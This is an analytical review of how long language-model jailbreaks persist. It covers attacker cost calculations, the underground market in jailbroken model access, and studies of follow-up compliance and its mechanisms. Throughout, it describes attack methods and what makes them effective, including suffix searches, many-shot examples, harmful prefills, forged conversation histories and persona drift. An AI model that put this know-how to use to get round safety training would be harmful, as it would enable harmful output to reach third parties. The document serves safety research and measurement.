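Attackers may still prefer a hosted model if it is more capable. Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that no downloadable uncensored model was as powerful as a criminal service that appeared to run on Google's Gemini. That advantage may be shrinking. Researchers from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimate that open-weight models now match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (December 2026).

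### What persistence saves

Suppose an attack takes 100 units of effort to construct, and the attacker has 50 questions. Constructing a separate attack for each question takes 50 × 100 = 5,000 units. If one attack works for all 50 questions and each then takes 1 unit to ask, the total is 100 + 50 = 150 units.

The second figure assumes that the model answers all 50 questions. If it stops complying after k answers and the attacker has to construct a new attack each time, the total is

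100 × ⌈50/k⌉ + 50

where the brackets mean rounding up. A second possibility is that the old attack still works in a new chat. The attacker then pays 100 units once and a small charge, say 2 units, for each restart.

| Answers before compliance lapses | Cost if each lapse requires a new attack | Cost if the old attack works in a new chat |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 150 |
| 10 | 550 | 158 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 168 |
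| 2 | 2,550 | 198 |
| 1 | 5,050 | 248 |

The middle column ends slightly above 5,000 because it also includes the work of asking each question. An attacker keeps most of the saving from persistence if the jailbreak lapses after ten answers, and about half if it lapses after two. If the model answers each follow-up query with probability s, and the first refusal ends the session, a session yields 1/(1 − s) answers on average, counting the first. That is ten answers when s is 90%, five when it is 80% and two when it is 50%. Lowering s from 90% to 80% roughly doubles the attacker's work.

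If the old attack works in a new chat, it hardly matters that the jailbreak wears off. Even an attacker who gets only one answer per conversation uses 248 units, about a twentieth of what the per-instance attack uses. Making a model recover quickly after a jailbreak therefore helps a provider little unless it also stops people from pasting the same text into a new conversation.

The figure of 100 is only an illustration. With the automated method that takes about twenty queries, 50 questions would take about 1,000 queries if each needed a separate attack, and about 70 if one attack were fully reusable. Persistence saves very little for someone who copies a working jailbreak from a website, because getting the jailbreak takes almost no effort. It helps most when a jailbreak took a lot of effort to make and is hard to use twice.

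### The trade in jailbroken access

The effort of building a jailbreak also matters less when one person builds it and many others use it. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of this trade, covered February to September 2023 and counted 212 malicious applications built on language models. Only 14 of them were commercial services, although Zhou and colleagues describe all 212 as services sold on underground markets. The other 198 were public projects on Poe and FlowGPT, where people can publish a chatbot made from an existing model and their own prompt.

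The public projects are the better evidence of reuse. Lin and colleagues recovered or inferred jailbreak prompts for 197 of the 198. The projects on FlowGPT had an average usage count of 10,603, against 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary projects. If a prompt took 100 units of effort to write, that is about a hundredth of a unit per use. These counts show reuse across sessions but provide little evidence about session persistence, because the platform supplies the stored prompt again in every conversation.

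Jailbreaks were less dominant among the 14 commercial services. Lin and colleagues classed three as using jailbreak prompts, five as using uncensored models and one as using an ordinary censored model. They could not obtain working samples of the other five. Subscriptions cost up to $199 a month. The best-known service, WormGPT, took in $28,325 in under two months. Lin and colleagues paid for it but never received access.

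The providers' power to cut off access had mixed effects. Three of the services stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024. But a Poe account demonstrating one commercial service ran undisturbed from July 2023 to March 2024 despite breaking the site's rules. After Lin and colleagues reported the public projects, 87 of 125 on Poe and 63 of 73 on FlowGPT remained available.

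Later counts measure different things, so they can't show whether the 212 has grown. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) reports that the security company Halcyon found 1,486 underground posts about AI tools in February 2026, up from 38 two months earlier. These figures count advertisements and other posts about several types of tool, and one seller can post many times.

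Individual cases show that people still sell jailbroken access. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that "jailbreak-as-a-service" was the dominant business model at the end of 2025. They studied Xanthorox, which charged $300 a month for what it called an uncensored model on its own machines, and concluded that it was probably passing requests to mainstream models. In July 2026, Mascellino's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* reported on a commercial hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models. In August, Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* described Kriminal.ai, which resells jailbroken access to Grok on the open web at five price levels.

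Much of the illicit trade in model access involves no jailbreak. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) links a market in discounted API access to high prices and providers' regional restrictions. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, describes resellers who illegally supply users in China. These customers may just want a model they can't otherwise buy or afford.

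Sellers also exaggerate. Kommersant reports that one "hacker AI", whose source code leaked, was an openly available Mistral model with instructions to act like an unrestricted AI. It mostly retold public articles on cybersecurity, and the advertised virus generator didn't exist. Of more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 had paid.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, doubt that such services matter much to crime more generally. Using a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, they concluded that people overstate the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors. Newcomers learn largely from other people and value the company as well as the knowledge. Low-skilled users got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, and most of the AI products criminals had adopted were mainstream and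 legitimate.

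## Does a model that has been jailbroken once keep complying?

After a successful jailbreak, a model will often answer harmful questions it would have refused in a new conversation. How often it does so depends on the model, the jailbreak and whether the new question builds on the first answer. Good measurements are scarce, because most researchers either stop at the first success or never ask the follow-up question in a new conversation for comparison.

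### Plain questions after a first attack

In the most direct test, *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025), Yang, Xiao and colleagues attacked a model once and then, in the same conversation, asked it a second harmful question in plain words. They tested 14 open models, including Llama 2 and Vicuna, and one hosted model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The models are old because the paper was first drafted in June 2024.

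The 320 first questions came from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Yang and colleagues applied four automated jailbreak methods to each question. GCG searches for a suffix to add to the request, PAIR and TAP use an attacker model to rewrite the request, and AutoDAN evolves new prompts from human-written jailbreaks. For Claude and some of the larger open models, they reused prompts built against smaller models.

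To test unrelated follow-ups, they drew ten other questions for each first question and asked each one as a second message, which made 3,200 follow-ups for every combination of model and attack. For related follow-ups, they sorted the first questions into six styles, such as computer code or step-by-step instructions, and wrote 11 follow-ups per style. These were general enough to suit almost any answer, such as "tell me more" or a question about what resources the second step requires.

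Averaged over the 15 models, the success rates were:

| | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 46.1% | 37.7% | 43.4% | 43.9% |
| Unrelated follow-up, after any first attempt | 21.1% | 20.4% | 21.2% | 28.7% |
| Unrelated follow-up, after a failed first attack | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| Related follow-up, after a successful first attack | 55.1% | 56.1% | 52.9% | 64.7% |

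Results varied widely around these averages. With AutoDAN, Zephyr answered 72% of unrelated follow-ups, while Llama 2 13B answered 1%. For related follow-ups, the rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 93% for Mistral 7B, both with AutoDAN. The 10% figure is based on very little data, because AutoDAN's first attack on Claude worked for only about one of the 320 questions.

### Separating successes from failures

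Yang and colleagues asked the unrelated follow-up questions even when the first attack had failed. Their 20–29% compliance rate therefore includes many conversations in which the model had refused the first question, so it understates how often a model complies after being jailbroken.

Their appendix gives the first-question success rates for each model, which is enough to separate the two groups. Let a be the share of first attacks that succeed, s the chance that the model answers a follow-up after a success, and t the chance after a failure. Then

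overall rate = a·s + (1 − a)·t

For Vicuna 7B attacked with GCG, a is 61.88%, the overall rate is 16.75% and t is 7.21%, so

s = (16.75 − 0.3812 × 7.21) / 0.6188 = 22.6%

Vicuna answered about 23% of unrelated questions after a successful GCG attack and 7% after a failed one. Llama 2 7B answered 10.0% after a success and 1.6% after a failure. The average over all 15 models was about 37% after a success and 9% after a failure.

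This calculation treats the 7.21% as a share of the follow-ups that came after failed attacks, but the paper doesn't state the denominator. If 7.21% were a share of all 3,200 follow-ups, Vicuna would have answered 15% of follow-ups after successful attacks and 19% after failed ones, which would reverse the result.

Two other entries support the first reading. Under the second, the figure after failures would be part of the overall rate and couldn't exceed it, but for Claude with AutoDAN the figure is 2.57% and the overall rate is 2.56%. Rounding could explain that difference. But the second reading would also mean that Zephyr, attacked with PAIR, answered 93% of follow-ups after refusing the first question and only 49% after answering it, which is hard to believe.

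### Would the model have answered anyway?

Persistence lift compares s with the chance of getting an answer to the same question in a new conversation. Yang and colleagues did not ask the questions that way. Fortunately, *HarmBench* (2024) reports how often 13 of the same models answered the same 320 questions with no attack at all, using the same kind of judge. Putting the two papers together gives a rough estimate of the lift:

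| Model | Asked plainly | After a failed GCG attack | After a successful GCG attack | After a successful AutoDAN attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 1.6% | 10.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 13.1% | 4.4% | 18.5% | 46.4% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 18.4% | 11.5% | 34.6% | 47.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 23.8% | 7.2% | 22.6% | 48.8% |
| Koala 7B | 38.1% | 13.1% | 44.7% | 37.5% |

Vicuna answered follow-up questions just as often when people asked them without any attack as it did after a successful GCG attack. It answered only a third as many after a failed attack. This gap seems to come mostly from the failed attacks, because a refusal earlier in the conversation makes Vicuna much less likely to answer the next question. Using failed attacks as the control would therefore wrongly suggest that a successful attack raises the answer rate by 15 points.

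AutoDAN had a larger effect than GCG, with an increase of 22 to 33 points for four of the five models and about zero for Koala. AutoDAN prompts contain general instructions that stay in the transcript, which might explain the difference from GCG, but nobody tested this here.

These estimates are crude. The two papers' success rates for GCG's first attack on these five models differ by up to six points, so the increases of five points for Qwen and seven for Koala could easily be noise. The nine-point increase for Llama 2 is more convincing, because that model answered only two of the 320 questions when asked plainly. Its AutoDAN figure is weaker evidence because it comes from about eight jailbroken conversations.

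Yang and colleagues suggest that after one success a model "might become a universally 'harmful' model" that can answer any later question. Zephyr comes closest, answering 93% of later questions after a successful AutoDAN attack. But it answers 68% of the questions when they are asked plainly, and *HarmBench* notes that its developers didn't train it to avoid harmful output. Llama 2 7B, which did have safety training, still refused about nine in ten unrelated questions after a successful GCG attack. An attacker who gives up on a conversation at the first refusal would therefore get about 1.1 answers per conversation, counting the first, and would need a new successful attack for almost every answer.

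The paper also reports a "gain", which it describes as a free lunch for the attacker. This is the share of the 320 questions that the model refused when they came first, despite the attack, but answered at least once as a follow-up. It averaged 9–12%, but each question came up as a follow-up about ten times. Even without any persistence, a question with a 5% chance of being answered each time would be answered at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time. Extra chances alone could also explain why the gain nearly doubled for two models when Yang and colleagues raised the number of follow-ups from 10 to 200.

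### Related questions and longer conversations

Related follow-ups succeeded much more often. The paper's text gives a range of roughly 30–40% for all models and attacks, but the averages in its tables are 53–65%. Joo, Koh and Jung (2025), in *Harmful Prompt Laundering*, found rates above 75% on all six models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when they asked a jailbroken model to refine its first answer.

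Neither group compared these follow-up questions with plain versions asked in a new conversation, and it isn't obvious what those versions would be. "Tell me more" means nothing in a new conversation. Someone who has just obtained the restaurant's secret bread recipe can ask how long to bake it, but in a new chat they would have to describe the bread first. A fair control would require rewriting each follow-up as a complete question.

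Scoring also partly explains the difference between related and unrelated questions. A quarter of the HarmBench questions ask for copyrighted text, and the judge for those counts a success only if the output matches the original. A small model may agree to recite a novel and still get the text wrong, which lowers the success rates for unrelated follow-ups. The related follow-ups had a different judge with looser rules.

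Claude's results are particularly hard to reconcile. In about 18 conversations jailbroken by a GCG attack, its compliance rate was 15% for related questions and, by the same arithmetic as before, 74% for unrelated ones. Compliance should be higher for related questions, as it was for most other models, so one of the figures may be unreliable.

Yang and colleagues then extended some conversations to five turns, using GCG on two Llama 2 models. Llama 2 7B answered 3.75% of second questions, then 78% of third questions, 80% of fourth and 67% of fifth. The jump after the second turn is almost certainly due to a change of denominator. The paper describes what happens "once the model responds to second-turn questions", so the later rates seem to cover only conversations in which the model answered the second question. If each rate is conditional on the turn before it, the model was still giving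 harmful answers at turn five in about 1.6% of the original conversations. The caption is also confusing because it names the related test set but describes the questions as unrelated.

Those surviving conversations are also unusual. If Llama 2 has already answered two harmful questions in a conversation, the attack is probably especially effective, so we can't infer from its later answers what a typical jailbreak would do.

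### How a judge's mistakes affect the lift

Suppose a judge recognises a share r of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes. If the true success rate is p, the judge reports

r·p + f·(1 − p)

If r and f are the same in the jailbroken conversation and the new one, the reported lift is the true lift multiplied by (r − f). With r at 90% and f at 10%, a true lift of 50 points would be reported as 40.

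A difference in f between the two conversations is a bigger problem. In a new conversation, a model that won't help usually gives a short refusal, which any judge can recognise. After a jailbreak, it may stay in character and discuss the subject without providing anything useful. If f is 20% in the jailbroken conversation and 2% in the new one, a model that never complies will appear to have a lift of 18 points, which is larger than any of the GCG lifts estimated above.

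Automated judges do make mistakes on replies of this sort. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels. The HarmBench classifier, which Yang's group used for unrelated questions, agreed with people on 88.3% of 400 replies, while *HarmBench* had reported 93.2% on its own test. Mu's second set contained 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals, and people counted only 73 as successful jailbreaks. In this set, one popular judge was right about only 65% of the replies it marked as successes. The best judge marked 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks as successes.

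For related follow-ups, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet score each reply from 1 to 5 and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful, though a 3 meant only "moderate safety concerns". They checked 100 replies by hand and found reasonable agreement on which were harmful (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Claude also saw the harmful first answer, with an instruction to ignore it. If it didn't fully ignore that answer, some harmless second answers will have been counted as harmful.

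### The same request with and without a history

Several studies keep the last request the same and vary the conversation before it, which is the comparison needed to measure persistence lift. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) used GPT-5 to generate 1,500 five-message scripts that begin with harmless questions and end with a harmful request. They sent each script's last message to seven models, both after the earlier messages and alone.

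| Model | Illegal activities: alone | With history | Offensive content: alone | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

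Nobody had jailbroken these models before the last message. Harmless earlier messages still raised GPT-4o's rate on illegal activities by 32 points, though they lowered its rate on offensive content by eight. They barely changed Gemini's rates.

A test of persistence should therefore include a third condition, in which the follow-up comes after a harmless conversation of similar length. Without it, researchers may attribute to the jailbreak an effect that any friendly conversation would have had. For GPT-4o, this could overstate the jailbreak's effect by tens of points.

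Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, took conversations that had led a model towards a harmful answer, kept the last question fixed and edited what came before it. Shortening the history or inserting refusals made the model less likely to comply. The effect of refusals fits the low rates after failed attacks in Yang's data. However, Li and colleagues end each conversation at the first fully harmful answer, so they measure how a history leads up to a jailbreak, not what follows one.

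*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compares stating a whole harmful aim in a single request with pursuing it in stages over a conversation. The conversations drew much more harmful output from all three models. But they differed from the single requests in wording as well as history, and splitting a request into milder parts might draw more harmful output even if the model had no access to the earlier parts.

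Two other papers have designs that would suit a study of persistence. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine models and measures each effect by comparing a request made in conversation with the identical request made with no prior conversation. It counts a reply as compliance only under a strict rule involving two judges. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) varies the number of harmless and harmful answers in the context separately, which makes it possible to test whether earlier harmful answers have an effect of their own or whether any earlier cooperation has the same effect.

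In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) found the opposite effect from most of this work. They added three example questions and answers to their jailbreak prompts. If an example contained a jailbroken answer, the model became more likely to refuse, whichever attack method they used. They dropped the approach and reported no figures.

This doesn't directly contradict a positive persistence lift. Liu and colleagues put the examples into the query itself, whereas a real jailbreak leaves a harmful reply in the conversation as the model's own turn. They also seem to have compared attacks that include examples with attacks that don't. An attack weakened by harmful examples could still get more answers than a plain question. Still, their remark is a reason not to assume that harmful text in the context always makes a model more compliant.

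### Constant pressure over a long conversation

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed conversations for much longer. They tested the open models GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the original request, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply.

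They counted depth in messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. For the short conversations, they generated two versions of every message and followed all the branches, with ten random seeds. For the long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request. The share of safe replies fell in every case:

| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
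|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The first-reply figures for the short conversations come from only 20 replies per row (two versions with ten seeds each), so 85% means 17 of 20. The later figures cover far more replies, and the fall is much too large to be sampling noise.

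The simulated user's messages became safer over time. After depth 30 to 40, Llama Guard labelled about half or more of them safe, while the model's replies continued to get worse. If each reply depended only on how harmful the latest message was, the replies should have improved. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the conversation history matters, but they add that a message can look safe and still pursue the harmful aim. "Go on" would be an example. Llama Guard's errors might also change as harmful text accumulates in a conversation.

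This test differs from one jailbreak followed by plain questions. The simulated user pursued the same goal in every message, and didn't open with a jailbreak or switch to a new subject to test whether compliance would spread. The rates also combine conversations in which the model had already given a harmful reply with ones in which it hadn't, and only the first group is relevant to persistence.

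For Llama-3.2-3B on the medical request, the share of safe replies fell from 100% to 43% over five further replies. If every conversation had the same chance of breaking at each reply and never recovered, about 84% of the remaining safe conversations would have survived each reply, and practically none would still be safe after 50 further replies. In fact, 22% of replies at that depth were safe. So either models sometimes go back to safe replies after an unsafe one, or some conversations resist much better than others. Salmani and Lewis could settle this by reporting how often a safe reply follows an unsafe one, and they recommend that future evaluations measure recovery.

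### Frontier models in 2026

Recent tests of the most capable models examine related questions but don't check whether a model keeps complying after a real jailbreak. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with three judges scoring each reply. Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, three in the first round and one in the second. Each stopped there, leaving unused up to nine rounds that could have shown whether the model kept complying.

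In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models a written history of three harmful actions and asked them to choose the next action. The 100 scenarios were set in fields such as finance and healthcare, and each offered two safe and two unsafe options. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe option. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose one in 48% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76%.

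In these tests, a model acting as an agent chose from a menu, and the experimenter supplied the harmful history, so the results may not carry over to a chat in which the model wrote the harmful reply itself. Gemini's 76% is also uncertain. It dropped to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options, and it has no baseline because he did not run the neutral prompt with a harmless history.

The models that had never chosen an unsafe option did so in 91–98% of scenarios when a sentence added to the system prompt told them to stay consistent with their past behaviour. With the same sentence but a harmless history, no model exceeded 8%. GPT-5.5 stayed at or below 3% after one harmful action and reached 76% after two. Smaller models from the same companies were much less affected, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 14% and GPT-5.4 nano at 7%.

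Many API customers can write both the system prompt and the conversation history, so a model's good behaviour under a neutral prompt is weak evidence that it will recover after a harmful turn in their conversations.

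## Why does earlier compliance make later compliance more likely?

A successful jailbreak can affect later replies in a chat only through the transcript, which contains the attacker's message and the model's harmful answer. The question is which parts of this text make another harmful answer more likely.

Some explanations refer to the model's activations instead of the transcript, such as a "drift" away from its usual character. The model computes those activations from the transcript, so drift describes how the transcript affects the model and isn't a separate cause.

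A first success can also predict a second one even if the harmful answer doesn't influence later answers. Suppose half of all jailbreak messages work on 90% of questions and the other half work on 10%. An attacker who has just obtained a harmful answer has a 90% chance of having used one of the stronger messages. That message stays in the transcript, so the attack succeeds on the next question 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, whether or not the harmful answer is deleted. The average for all messages is 50%.

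### Earlier answers as examples to imitate

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. If a user lists three English words with their French translations and then adds a fourth English word, the model will usually translate it without having been trained on that list. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), researchers first demonstrated this ability in GPT-3 and are still studying how it works. A harmful question followed by a full answer is also an example, from which the model can pick up the pattern of answering such questions.

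In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues (2024) filled long prompts with exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then put the question they wanted answered at the end. Adding more examples made harmful responses more likely in models such as Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The attack still worked when they changed the format, style or subject of the examples.

Anil and colleagues found that the effect follows a power law, up to hundreds of examples. If p is the probability that the model gives to a harmful response and n is the number of examples, then roughly

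−ln p = C · n^(−a)

where C and a depend on the model and the task. With invented values of C = 8 and a = 0.5, p is 0.03% after one example, 1.8% after four, 14% after 16 and 37% after 64. The curves had a similar shape for harmless tasks such as trivia questions, so the attack probably relies on the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B.

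An ordinary jailbreak leaves one example in the transcript instead of hundreds. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested smaller numbers on more recent models. These were the success rates with text examples:

| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | 29.2% | 35.7% | 46.9% |
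| Gemini 3.5 | 19.3% | 37.6% | 40.1% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.5% | 43.5% | 53.1% | 61.7% |

They also spread the examples over the turns of a conversation with Qwen3-VL-8B, which is closer to a real chat. The success rate was 23.7% after one harmful exchange, 28.8% after two, 38.2% after four and 47.1% after eight. The difference between no examples and one was about the size of the reported error, so a single harmful answer from elsewhere had little or no effect.

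Examples worked better when they covered more subjects. On GPT-5.4, eight text examples from a single category of harm gave a success rate of 26.2%, while eight examples from eight categories gave 41.9%. This suggests that an attacker who already has answers on several subjects will find it easier to move to a new one.

Other experiments found smaller effects on hosted models. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured success rates of about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro after 32 harmful examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached 11% and 12% after 256 examples. The two groups used different questions and judges, and Zhang, Mistry and colleagues made their examples more effective by adding adversarial perturbations.

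In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the harmful answers. A model might imitate its own answers more readily because they are in its usual wording, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of answer.

### How the first few words decide a reply

Models usually refuse at the start of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then gave the same instructions to the base version, which has had no safety training, and 68.6% of its replies were harmful. When they began each of the base version's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", only 2.1% were harmful.

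Qi and colleagues also ran the trained and base versions on the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence, or how far apart their probability distributions were, at each token. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so safety training had mainly changed how replies begin, which they call shallow alignment. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies from the trained models rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied opening got longer.

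Shallow alignment helps explain why a model that starts a harmful answer tends to finish it, but not why the model would answer the next question. Safety training has its strongest effect at the start of a reply, so on this account alone, the model should have a fresh chance to refuse at every turn.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of this fresh chance. They inserted a second copy of the marker that opens each of the model's turns into the middle of a harmful reply. Without the extra marker, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a harmful opening of 100 tokens, but with it the model refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. In several families of open models, a simple classifier using the model's internal values at the marker also distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5%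 accuracy.

The model can therefore still refuse at the next marker after a harmful passage in its own turn. This is some evidence against strong persistence, but the tests with supplied openings included neither a jailbreak message nor a new question.

Shallow alignment could still make persistence worse in combination with another cause. The chance of a harmful reply is

P(harmful reply) = P(no refusal at the start) × P(harmful content, given no refusal at the start)

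Suppose a model that starts without refusing goes on to give harmful content 60% of the time. If the transcript raises the chance of such a start from 5% to 40%, the rate of harmful replies rises from 3% to 24%. Training that covers later parts of the reply would reduce the 60%. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method at positions 20 to 100. But something else must explain why an earlier harmful answer would make the model more likely to start without refusing.

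### A direction for refusal

A model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Researchers can treat this list as a point in space and measure how far it lies along a particular direction.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction linked to refusal in 13 open chat models. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations just before the reply and took the difference:

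r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

Arditi and colleagues computed r at several layers and token positions, and kept the version that most affected refusals. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but refused far fewer when the researchers erased the component along r. Adding r increased refusals. One model then declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

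An earlier jailbreak might reduce the activation along r at the start of the next reply, making a refusal less likely. Arditi and colleagues tested only single instructions, so their results don't show whether this happens. They also caution that r might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

Later work suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single switch. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals made because a model lacked some ability. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful but fail to refuse it.

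This difference affects how far compliance should spread. If an earlier answer weakens refusal in general, compliance should spread even to unrelated harmful questions. If the conversation makes one subject look harmless, compliance should spread mostly to related questions.

### How a conversation changes the model's representations

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran automated versions of Crescendo, the attack that escalates from harmless-looking messages, against Llama 3 8B and a hardened copy. The hardening, known as circuit breakers, disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful output. With this hardening, single-message attacks had an average success rate of 3.8% in earlier tests, but Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time against the hardened copy, compared with 64.2%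 against the original model.

They then examined five successful jailbreak conversations they had conducted by hand. They trained a classifier on 4,800 single-turn exchanges to tell harmful from harmless text by the model's activations. It was over 99% accurate on new exchanges of this type. Next, they ran the final harmful answer from each conversation through the model again with varying amounts of the earlier conversation. The classifier generally labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful when more turns were included. The largest drop usually came from adding one earlier turn.

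Bullwinkel and colleagues tried three changes to the history:

- When they stopped the model's earlier replies from influencing the final answer, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose in some conversations but changed little in others.
- When they replaced the history with a direct harmful request, the share rose consistently.
- When they pasted the whole history into a single user message, the results were almost the same as for the original conversation.

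The user's messages therefore seem to have caused much of the effect, and labeling the earlier replies "assistant" made little difference. This supports the concern about API customers who forge a conversation history, since text may influence the model regardless of who wrote it.

The study covers the turns leading up to a jailbreak, so the model's earlier replies were mostly harmless. It also measures how a model represents a fixed answer, which may differ from how likely the model is to write it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may have detected some other difference between Crescendo conversations and single exchanges. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) could separate jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones by the activations in particular layers, but they also don't take this as evidence that those layers cause the jailbreak.

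Chen and colleagues found a comparable change with harmful exchanges. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of them before a fixed harmful question and recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. As the number of exchanges increased, the activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful prompts towards the region typical of harmless ones. After one exchange, they were still in the harmful region and the model refused.

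Chen and colleagues argue that the examples act like a temporary round of training on harmful data. Their derivation treats the examples' effect as a small change to the weights and ignores higher-order terms. The analogy is useful, but it doesn't show that reading harmful answers is equivalent to training on them. The model's actual weights stay the same, and the effect disappears when the examples are removed.

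### Drift away from the assistant persona

Role-play jailbreaks suggest another explanation, that the model moves away from its usual assistant character and stays away. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this movement in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard, and recorded its activations. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, can be used to score how close any reply is to the usual assistant.

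Lu and colleagues tested language models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, though nobody was trying to jailbreak them.

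Lu and colleagues conclude that the drift depended more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position. A numerical summary of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in the reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A model might therefore drift for many turns mostly because the user keeps sending the same type of message.

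If a language model's position depends mainly on the user's latest message, drift may not last long after a jailbreak. Practical how-to questions were among the messages that kept models close to their usual assistant character, and plain follow-up requests often take that form. An attacker who drops the role play and asks such a question might bring the model back to that character. But the latest message also reflects the conversation so far, as Lu and colleagues note. A statistical model that included both the latest message and the language model's previous position would show how much the earlier drift adds to the effect of the latest message.

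In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the model a role in the system prompt, asked a first question unrelated to the role, and then asked a harmful question. They used 2,750 different first turns and 440 harmful questions. The further the model was from the assistant persona in its first reply, the more harmful its second reply tended to be, with correlations of 0.39–0.52. Squaring these correlations shows that the model's position in the first reply accounts for about 15–27% of the variation in harmfulness.

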